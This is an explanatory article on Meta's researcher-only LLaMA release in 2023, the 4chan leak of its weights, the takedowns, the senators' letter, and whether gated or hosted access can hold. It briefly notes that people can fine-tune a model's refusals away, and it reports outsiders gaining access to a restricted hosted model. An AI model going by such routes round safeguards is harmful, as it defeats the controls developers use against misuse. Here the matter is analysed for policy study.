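# Meta's researcher-only release of LLaMA and the leak of its weights in 2023

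## What Meta released, to whom, and how the weights got out

LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. A week later, a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta defended its application process and asked websites to remove copies. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which was free for research and most commercial use.

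### Weights, fine-tuning and the forms of release

A language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and repeats the step to produce longer text. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. LLaMA has billions of them. The software that runs the model is separate and much smaller. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew this distinction at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on 19 September 2023 (transcript published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He called LLaMA's code simple and not particularly innovative, and said the weights were the expensive part, which only large companies could afford to produce at the time.

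Someone who has the weights file can run the model on their own machine and change it, without needing anything more from the developer or letting the developer see what they do. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it behaves differently. The result is a derivative model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned for conversation. LLaMA came without such tuning, and The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* compared it to an apartment block with power and plumbing but no doors, floors or furniture.

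A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let users send text to the model. This is called hosted access, and OpenAI offered GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* pointed out that hosting allowed OpenAI to control applications and filter violent or sexual content. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without licence conditions. Meta chose an option between these two for LLaMA, a gated weight release, in which it gave the weights only to applicants it approved, under a licence. The developer in a gated release controls who receives a copy from it, but after that the restriction depends on what the recipients do.

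People described the release in conflicting terms at the time. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement of 24 February, described Meta as "publicly releasing" the model, and reporters called it an open-source package, but LeCun told the senators that LLaMA "was not made open source". The confusion is easy to understand, because Meta published the code for running the model but not the weights.

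### The model

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the announcement, describes the four sizes. A token, the unit used to count training text, is a word or a piece of one. The last column below gives the storage space each model needs at two bytes per weight, a common format.

| Name | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Size at two bytes per weight |
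|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 13 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 65 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 130 GB |

All the training text was publicly available. About 82 per cent came from filtered web crawls, and the rest from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Training the largest model took roughly 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. Hardly anyone outside a large company could have repeated that training, but copying the resulting weights took only a fast internet connection and some disk space.

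Touvron and colleagues designed the models to be small for what they could do. Earlier researchers had studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running a model afterwards. Training a small model for much longer than that is an expensive way to reach a given level of performance, but the model then costs less to run each time somebody uses it. They found that their 7-billion-weight model kept improving even after a trillion tokens.

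The LLaMA paper's best-known result is that LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which the paper reports both models' results. The margin was wide on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 against 60.5), and negligible on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage (79.2 against 78.9). GPT-3 was nearly three years old when LLaMA was released, and The Verge warned that benchmarks are notorious for translating poorly to real use. LLaMA-65B competed with the best models whose results were public in early 2023, though it trailed DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM by a few points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

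For people outside the large laboratories, the comparison with GPT-3 mattered mainly because of the hardware. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 would fill about 350 gigabytes of memory and need a cluster of expensive GPUs, and OpenAI did not release its weights. LLaMA-13B ran on a single GPU, such as an Nvidia A100, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. A university group could therefore inspect and retrain a model of roughly GPT-3's standard and test remedies for its faults. Meta gave this as the purpose of the release, saying that researchers without access to large infrastructure had been unable to study how such models work or to reduce their bias, toxicity and false statements. Open models already existed, but Touvron and colleagues judged none of them competitive with Chinchilla or with the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

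Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the main constraint on using the leaked weights, since most people did not own the hardware to run the largest LLaMA.

### Why Meta chose a gate

Meta's AI laboratory had a habit of publishing its models. The last before LLaMA was Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, which it released in November 2022 with a public demonstration and open access to the model itself. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), the demonstration cited papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists were appalled, and Meta shut Galactica down after three days. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became a worldwide success although it also made things up.

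When somebody asked LeCun why LLaMA required an application, he wrote on X that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society.

The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's legal and policy staff were a second source of caution. Early in 2023, LeCun urged Zuckerberg to match OpenAI's technology. He had long argued that publishing code would draw in outside developers and help Meta improve faster. A team in Paris had nearly finished a model called Genesis and wanted to release it as open source. The legal and policy staff objected, according to five people familiar with the discussion. The staff reminded Zuckerberg of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Meta's platforms, and of the scrutiny from Congress and the press after the 2016 election. They argued that Meta would be blamed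 if someone misused an open model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned that an open approach could attract regulators who were already targeting the company, according to two people.

In late January Zuckerberg told executives that he wanted to move fast. Genesis became LLaMA, and Meta released it to researchers only.

The restricted release was probably a compromise that gave the scientists their release and the lawyers a restriction, but this is an inference. The article relies on unnamed people who spoke months after the leak, and it does not report who proposed the application process or why Zuckerberg accepted it. LeCun's remark about Galactica is consistent with a compromise, since the vitriol would have strengthened the lawyers' case. Meta's official reasons were different. Meta said in the announcement that the noncommercial licence was there "to maintain integrity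 and prevent misuse", and LeCun told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the restricted release was a way to test what people could use the system for.

### Who received the weights

Applicants filled in an online form. Meta said it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and industry research laboratories around the world. These categories were very broad, and the announcement gave no criteria for choosing among applicants. Successful applicants received a download link.

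The New York Times reported that about 4,000 researchers outside Meta got the model. The newspaper did not date that figure, so fewer people may have had the files on the day of the leak. It also reported more than 100,000 requests for access. That was the total by July 2023, long after the leak had made LLaMA famous, so it is a poor guide to how many applications Meta received in the first week.

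The evidence on how closely Meta vetted applicants is thin and comes mostly from complaints and anecdotes. According to numerous Reddit comments cited by The Decoder, Meta gave access without much questioning. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported the opposite complaint from applicants, including industry researchers, who said Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason. Both could be true if the process was hurried. LeCun later told the senators that Meta "vetted the people who could download the model" and reserved it for researchers and academics. His description was narrower than the announcement, which also invited applications from government and civil society, and he did not say in that answer what the vetting involved.

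### The leak

The first link appeared in a 4chan thread where users discussed their experiences of role-playing with chatbots. It led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so shutting down a single server can't stop it.

Most accounts date the post to Friday 3 March 2023, including CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. That is 16:15 UTC, when it was also Thursday in London, New York and San Francisco, so time zones do not explain the difference. Either the magazine has the wrong day, or the others counted from when the link spread beyond 4chan. 3 March is the safer date for the leak as a public event, though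 the first post may be some hours older.

Meta published LLaMA's code on GitHub, where any user can propose a change to a project's pages. One user then proposed adding the torrent link next to Meta's application form, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The proposal was plainly a dig at the application process, and Analytics India Magazine took it as one.

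The torrent also contained a working link to Meta's own server. Meta had sent the link to one approved applicant, the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), described the discovery in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript. Presser had started the torrent, faced a wait of more than sixteen hours, and found the link while looking through the files that had already arrived. Downloading from Meta's server was far faster than using the torrent, and Presser told everyone about it.

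Meta closed the link within two hours. Presser then set to work and, 90 minutes later, had a complete copy on a commercial storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, along with a script to download the files from it. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views within days.

The page for shawwn's *llama-dl* script listed the whole download as 219 gigabytes, or 235 billion bytes. The four models have about 117 billion weights in total, which at two bytes each comes to the same figure, so the copy was the expected size for the full set. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer who also had access to the official version, compared it with the leaked one and told The Verge that they matched.

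Some people had speculated that a Meta employee leaked the model. Presser thought an outside recipient was more likely, and expected that Meta could identify the person from its list of issued personal links. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. None of these reports gives the person's real name or says that Meta took action against them. Better vetting or tracing might not have prevented the leak, since a single careless or willing recipient was enough to cause it.

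For the first few days, many downloaders thought the model was defective because its output rambled and repeated itself. Presser traced this to the default settings in Meta's code, which included no penalty for repetition, and on 7 March directed downloaders to a corrected version. Some of the disappointment came from people typing questions, as they would to ChatGPT, into a model that only continues text. Presser advised people who wanted an explanation of relativity to type the beginning of a sentence that explains it.

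Others worked on the hardware problem that Biderman had described. A user quoted on Presser's page ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour by storing each weight less precisely. Analytics India Magazine reported that people were running LLaMA on one RTX 3060, a graphics card for home computers, and that a researcher had the 7-billion-parameter version producing several words a second on an ordinary desktop processor. All this happened within about a week of the post.

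### Meta's response

Meta neither denied the leak nor changed course. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that its release strategy still allowed it "to balance responsibility and openness". The spokesperson conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", though by then anyone could download the file. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the leaked files were genuine or where they had come from. It said that it would keep sharing the model with selected researchers only, according to *Llama drama as Meta's mega language model leaks*. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research*, noted that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices. Nick Clegg, Meta's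 president of global affairs, was more candid in 2024, when he told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA behind closed doors "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown notices, which are copyright complaints asking a website to remove material. Vice reported one within days of the leak. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shared the text of a complaint about one user's copy of the weights. In it, Meta called the copy an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue cautioned users against uploading the weights.

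The largest removal began on 20 March. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent by a contractor called OpSec Online, asked GitHub to remove Presser's project. Other GitHub users had copied the project, and OpSec stated that all or most of the copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub accepted this and on 21 March disabled the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders). Presser's project was a script for downloading LLaMA, and OpSec had worded the complaint to cover "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting. The removal had less effect than the number of repositories suggests, because the weights were on the storage service and in the torrent, which a notice to GitHub could not affect.

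The notice depended on Meta owning a copyright in LLaMA, which is open to doubt. Copyright protects creative expression, whereas weights are numbers that a computer produces by processing other people's text. GitHub's compliance did not settle the question, because under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act a website acts on the complainant's statement, without needing a court ruling. The person whose material it removes can reply with a counter-notice.

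The text of one such counter-notice, dated 31 March 2023, is still online, below the prompt that someone gave a language model to write it. It argues that most of LLaMA's training data is in the public domain, that a model captures facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover, and that weights are functional, the product of mathematics rather than creative choice. It also invokes the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression that is inseparable from the idea behind it. The first argument is weak, because text that anyone can read on the web may still be under copyright. The computer code in LLaMA's training data, for example, came from projects whose owners had licensed it. The argument that weights are functional is more serious, because it would apply whatever the training data had been. The text still has blanks for the sender's name, address and telephone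 number, and no source shows that anyone filed it.

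## Can weights given to approved researchers stay restricted?

One leak does not prove that every gated release will fail. The general case against gating is an argument in four steps:

1. Every approved recipient gets a complete working copy of the model.
2. Among many recipients, somebody will pass the copy on.
3. Nobody can recall a copy once it is public.
4. From then on, the gate restrains only the people who choose to obey it.

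Much of this reasoning predates LLaMA. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) warned that recipients can easily pass on what a developer shares, and that the developer cannot take it back. It is close to certain that a developer cannot recall shared weights, but whether somebody will leak them is a matter of probability. The conclusion also overlooks some people whom LLaMA's licence continued to restrain.

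### Could recipients get less than a complete copy?

Meta's approved applicants downloaded ordinary files that worked on any suitable machine. Shevlane describes several ways a developer could make released weights harder to reuse. The developer can train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which can be stored on protected hardware. It can add extra weights that make performance collapse if anyone alters the model, so that fine-tuning fails. Licence keys that expire could let the developer end access altogether. Even so, Shevlane calls controlling software on other people's computers "an uphill struggle".

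Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that this stopped only the users who could not replace the code, since anyone who found a substitute online could use the full model.

These methods also conflict with the reason for sharing weights with researchers. Researchers often have to read and change the weights to test fixes for a model's faults, and preventing fine-tuning blocks much of that work. A developer can therefore avoid handing over a complete working copy, but mostly by giving researchers something less useful.

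### How likely is a leak?

Suppose n people hold copies and each leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nobody has measured p, so the table below is an illustration. It includes LLaMA's roughly 4,000 recipients and the 668 organisations that Meta had approved by July 2022 for an earlier model, OPT-175B.

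| Recipients (n) | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 10,000 | Approximate p that keeps the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 668 | 49% | 6% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% | 1 in 78,000 |

With 4,000 recipients, a leak is almost certain even if 999 in every 1,000 people are trustworthy. Keeping the risk of a leak to 5% would require each recipient's chance of leaking the weights to be about 1 in 78,000, and no application form can select people that finely. That chance also covers the whole period for which the developer wants the weights to stay private, and someone who is careful for a month may be careless over two years.

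Recipients do not behave independently. A credible threat of legal action makes all of them more cautious, and a model's fame tempts all of them to leak it. This changes the chance of a leak even when the average p stays the same. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody outside wants the model, in which case no recipient leaks it, and an even chance that demand is so strong that each of 4,000 recipients leaks it with probability 2 in 1,000. The average p is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one leak is about 50 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if recipients acted independently, because leaks happen only if outsiders want the model. "Somebody will pass it on" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is nearly right for a famous model with thousands of recipients.

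Developers can try to lower p by marking each copy so that they can trace a leak to its source. Meta's personal download links partly served this purpose, but the link Presser found in the torrent was in a separate file, which a more careful leaker would have deleted. A mark inside the weights, such as tiny changes to the numbers in each recipient's copy, would be harder to remove. Di Ferrante found that the leaked copy matched an official one, so LLaMA probably had no such mark, though The Verge did not describe how thorough the comparison was.

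### Gates that held and gates that failed

Meta had used a similar approval process for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that it announced in May 2022 and offered to researchers under a noncommercial licence. By late July, it had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 organisations, including about 300 universities (Meta, 2022). Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to people with earlier publications, an email address at a university or industry laboratory, and a detailed research plan. The model seems to have stayed private at least until LLaMA leaked, since Fortune (2023) quotes Vice's description of that leak as the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. This evidence is indirect, and Vice could have missed a leak that drew no attention.

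Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, was restricted for a much shorter period in August 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to approved researchers and promised a public release soon. 80 Level reported that the developers had limited the weights to academic research as a precaution against misuse. The research licence barred recipients from distributing the weights "directly or indirectly" without consent. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) replaced those terms with an open licence dated 22 August. By then, someone had reportedly broken the restriction by leaking the model on 4chan, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. The entry dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the open licence. It relies on a single news article, so the leak is plausible but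 not well documented.

The French company Mistral gave a model to only a few customers, but it still leaked. Around 28 January 2024, a user posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer was the source. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, which means that its weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on weaker computers, but users still rated it among the best open models. It also carried a watermark, though VentureBeat does not report whether this helped Mistral find the source. Mensch did not name the employee or demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Instead, he left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He called the model old, so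 Mistral may have had little to protect.

How many outsiders wanted a model and could run it explains the leaks better than how many recipients it had. A model leaked from Mistral's few customers, while hundreds of organisations apparently kept OPT-175B private. Meta's careful screening may have helped with OPT-175B, but Mistral also selected its customers. Stable Diffusion needed a GPU with only 10 gigabytes of memory, LLaMA-13B ran on a single GPU, and the leaked Mistral copy was already compressed. OPT-175B was as large as GPT-3, too large for a hobbyist's equipment, and it came out six months before ChatGPT made language models famous, so it may have stayed private because few people tried to get it.

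Four cases are too few to confirm this. A list of known cases also probably overstates how often restrictions fail, because leaks make the news more often than restrictions that hold. OPT-175B's record could easily be luck. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a group of 668 would avoid a leak about half the time.

### Can a developer recall a leaked model?

Meta's takedown notices made LLaMA harder to find, and a casual searcher who followed a dead link might have given up. But Presser pointed out on shawwn's project page that the torrent "isn't going anywhere," so a determined person would have kept looking.

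A year after the leak, Meta had found no way to regain control of LLaMA's weights. In a Federal Register (2024) notice, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public whether this could be done for any weights that were already widely available. It also asked what the methods would cost and how reliable they were.

A leaked model can't be recalled, but it matters less once people can freely get better ones, though it could still be used to cause harm before then. Presser compared LLaMA with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 over fears of misuse, and wrote that four years later no one really cared about that model.

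### Whom did the gate still restrain?

Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all". He said the model was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar complaint, citing a Stanford team that was withholding the weights of its derivative model, Alpaca, while it talked to Meta.

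A restriction still has some value if only law-abiding people follow it. A company could not build a product on the leaked weights without legal risk. Presser warned that anyone who sold access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. But Presser also noted that Nvidia had never seemed to care enough to act against the image site Artbreeder, which had used Nvidia's StyleGAN, a model released on similar terms.

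Many people seem to have taken the licence seriously. The New York Times reported 100,000 or more access requests, most of which probably came after the leak, when the applicants could have downloaded the files without asking. According to Goldman, researchers and developers also pressed Meta's leaders to release the model openly, so an unlicensed copy evidently did not meet their needs.

The licence therefore still discouraged some commercial use, but it did little to stop fraud or spam, because people who plan to break the law have no reason to respect a software licence. Meserole's criticism is sound on that point, since the licence's stated purpose was to prevent misuse. However, the public had more access to the model than "the worst place of all" suggests, since hobbyists were soon running it at home.

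Restricting who receives the weights also does little to control how recipients use them. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built from LLaMA-13B on the messaging service Discord. Users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that the copy was a legitimate download. If so, an approved recipient had let other people use the model without leaking the weights, and tighter control of copying would not have prevented it.

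Biderman was concerned about the harm to later researchers. She told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology, it would "make it harder for people to release things". A developer whose restricted weights have leaked has reason to keep its next weights private, but it also has reason to stop limiting access to approved researchers and publish them, as Meta did with Llama 2. Either choice would mean fewer restricted releases, but only keeping the weights private would reduce researchers' access.

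### What would hosted access have changed?

Shevlane proposes structured access, in which developers let people use a model but control how they use it and prevent them from modifying or reproducing it. A weights file is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Structured access provides the tool without the information, and hosting the model is the most practical way to do this. The developer can require users to log in, monitor what they do, limit the number of requests, block anyone who breaks the rules and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. Meta gave up these powers when it sent out the weights. The U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's approach with the centralised access that other companies offered.

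Offering a model only through a hosted service limits research. Researchers who can only send it text cannot examine its weights, trace how it reaches an answer or retrain it freely, and they must rely on the developer to keep that version running. Shevlane suggested ways to restore some of this access. A developer could vet a proposed modification and then make it on its own computers. It could also run programs that researchers had written to analyse the model's inner workings, and return the results. Or it could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. This last option relies on the recipients' discretion, as a gated release does, but a researcher who broke the promise might reveal only part of the model.

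Hosting also gives the developer power over the people who study its product. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane also notes that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it, but no say over how anyone else does. This is a good answer to the claim that open weights put the public in charge, but it is less help to a researcher whose findings might embarrass the company, unless an outside body guarantees access.

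Limits on hosted access can fail too. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private Discord chat, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had gained access on the day of the announcement. They guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company. They had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating.

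Despite its headline, the article does not report that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut the intruders out, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. But a developer can shut intruders out only once it knows about the intrusion.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorised access "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that each additional person raised the risk. His reasoning is the same as in the leak calculation, with employees as the recipients. Several thousand people at the 668 organisations with OPT-175B may likewise have been able to copy the files.

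### How many recipients make weights "widely available"?

The difficulty of counting recipients also matters for regulation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights were "widely available". The NTIA, which took on the study, acknowledged in its Federal Register notice that the term had no clear definition. It asked whether the definition should depend on the number of recipients and, if so, what the threshold should be, giving 10,000 entities, 1 million entities and open publication as examples. The agency received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

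LLaMA had about 4,000 approved recipients, fewer than even the lowest of those thresholds, 10,000, so a rule based on that threshold would have treated the weights as restricted until somebody posted them on 4chan. A regulator could catch such cases earlier by asking how likely a planned release is to leak, but it would have to estimate the probability of a leak before the release, with only a handful of past cases to go on.

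## Should Meta have foreseen the leak, and what harm followed?

Three months after the leak, two US senators told Zuckerberg that Meta should have expected it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. In their U.S. Senate letter of 6 June 2023 they made four main points:

1. Wide distribution was predictable, because Meta let researchers download the whole model with seemingly minimal protections.
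2. Meta appeared not to have made any meaningful assessment of that risk before the release.
3. LLaMA would carry out requests that ChatGPT refused.
4. A company can correct a model that it hosts and respond to abuse, whereas released weights stay available to criminals.

The senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse on ethical grounds to write a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", but LLaMA would produce it. They said LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

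The senators also made a case for openness in their letter. They accepted that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can download, and that this is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4. They also worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would stifle competition and entrench the largest firms.

They put nine questions to Zuckerberg, with a deadline of 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had set up against a leak, and whom it had consulted. They also asked whether Meta had tracked LLaMA's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms, and whether it had considered hosted access or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. They asked if Meta had a threshold, such as a certain capability or number of parameters, above which it would withhold a model from the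 public. The last two questions were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

The senators had partly made up their minds before hearing Meta's answers. Senator Josh Hawley's office described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal in the press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), even though the senators were still asking in their letter what the vetting had been.

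The letter also combines three separate charges: that Meta could have foreseen the leak, that it failed to assess the risk, and that the release did harm. A company might foresee a leak and reasonably accept it because it expects little harm, and a careless company's release might happen to do no harm.

### Was the leak foreseeable?

Meta had some reason for confidence in February 2023, having given OPT-175B to hundreds of organisations, apparently without a leak. Even some informed observers did not expect LLaMA to leak. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a March 2023 post on AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, includes questions from their colleague Matt Salganik, who was surprised by the leak and asked whether anything like it had happened before. They replied that a leak was very likely with thousands of recipients, and that many people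 in technology, perhaps most, felt strongly about open science and thought it unjust for companies to hoard such models.

The reply had the benefit of hindsight, but Meta could have reasoned the same way before the release. Shevlane had already warned in print about recipients passing models on, and Stable Diffusion had reportedly leaked six months earlier. Meta also knew that LLaMA, unlike OPT-175B, was small enough for many outsiders to run, which made a leak more tempting. A leak was likely enough that Meta should have decided in advance whether it could accept one.

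The senators hinted that Meta may have wanted the leak. They wrote that Meta called the release a leak, but that its chief AI scientist had said open models were key to its commercial success. This gives Meta a motive for publishing models openly, but it is not evidence that Meta wanted LLaMA to leak, and the takedown notices suggest that it did not.

### Did Meta assess the risk?

The senators conceded that Meta had published technical measurements of bias. The LLaMA paper also reports tests of toxicity and truthfulness. Touvron and colleagues gave the models about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic service to score the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The largest model, LLaMA-65B, produced the most toxic text, averaging 0.128 on plain prompts and 0.141 on prompts that asked it to be polite and respectful. On a test of social stereotypes, it showed slightly less bias than GPT-3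 overall but more on religion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from models, it answered truthfully 57 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

Meta also wrote a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. In the "Ethical considerations" section of the copy published as Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card*, Meta warned that LLaMA could generate misinformation and harmful or offensive content, and said that nobody should use it to inform decisions about matters central to human life. Meta told developers not to build applications on the model without further work on the risks.

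The senators wrote that Meta appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". The model card shows that Meta did consider ethics, but the senators were closer to right about public release. Meta tested what LLaMA produced in response to standard prompts, not how much it would help someone commit fraud. Neither the model card nor the paper's section on bias, toxicity and misinformation covers what might happen if the weights spread beyond approved researchers.

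Meta may have made an assessment that it did not publish. The New York Times reported that Meta's legal and policy staff had warned before the release that people would blame the company for misuse of an open model. Meta had therefore discussed misuse when it argued over whether to publish the weights, but the newspaper did not report that anyone asked what would happen if a restricted release failed.

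### The comparison with ChatGPT

LLaMA is a base model, without the further training that OpenAI used to make ChatGPT converse and refuse some requests. Meta said in the model card that it had not trained LLaMA with human feedback, and that the model could therefore produce toxic or offensive text. The senators' example shows that LLaMA lacked this training, but it does not show that LLaMA was better at fraud than ChatGPT.

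Adding refusals to LLaMA before the release would have helped only a little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who have a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away. Refusals would still have deterred people without the skill or patience to do that. Refusals do not fully protect a hosted model either, and the senators cited the use of ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud.

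The senators had a stronger case when they said that a developer cannot correct or withdraw released weights. Kapoor and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to open models, agree, and they cite LLaMA to show that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

### How Meta and open-source researchers replied

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a staff meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research" but did not answer any of the nine questions.

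Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but that the release was not an unacceptable risk. He argued that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than existing open models. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion. But size is a poor measure of capability here, because Meta had designed LLaMA to do more with fewer parameters. On MMLU, a broad academic test, Touvron and colleagues reported 63.4 per cent for LLaMA-65B and 33.6 per cent for GPT-NeoX.

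Manning also concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models, pointing to Falcon, a better model that a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since made available. Falcon was new in June, which suggests that the leak gave the public a strong model some months early, a smaller effect than the senators feared.

Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together, a company working on an open reproduction of LLaMA, called the letter a misguided attempt to limit access to a new technology. Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers had much cheaper ways of writing messages. His experience makes him an informed source on bulk spam, but his point is less relevant to fraud that depends on a convincing conversation with one victim.

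Some other objections concerned motives. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as though OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft, through OpenAI, was "running scared" of open-source competition. Neither offered VentureBeat evidence of a link to the letter, and a competitor's interest in restricting open models would not make the senators' points false. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that letters like this one could frighten companies into dropping open models without Congress ever passing a law.

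### Predictions of harm and the idea of marginal risk

The argument about harm began within days of the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by The Verge, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared each new release to another roll of the dice, because someone might discover a dangerous ability in a model that was already widely available.

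Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed with the prediction of a wave of misuse. They wrote that models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. Students had cheated with language models and websites had filled up with machine-written text, but the people responsible wanted to save time or make money, not to hurt anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the cost of writing lies does not limit propaganda, and that a fraudster's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for the fraud.

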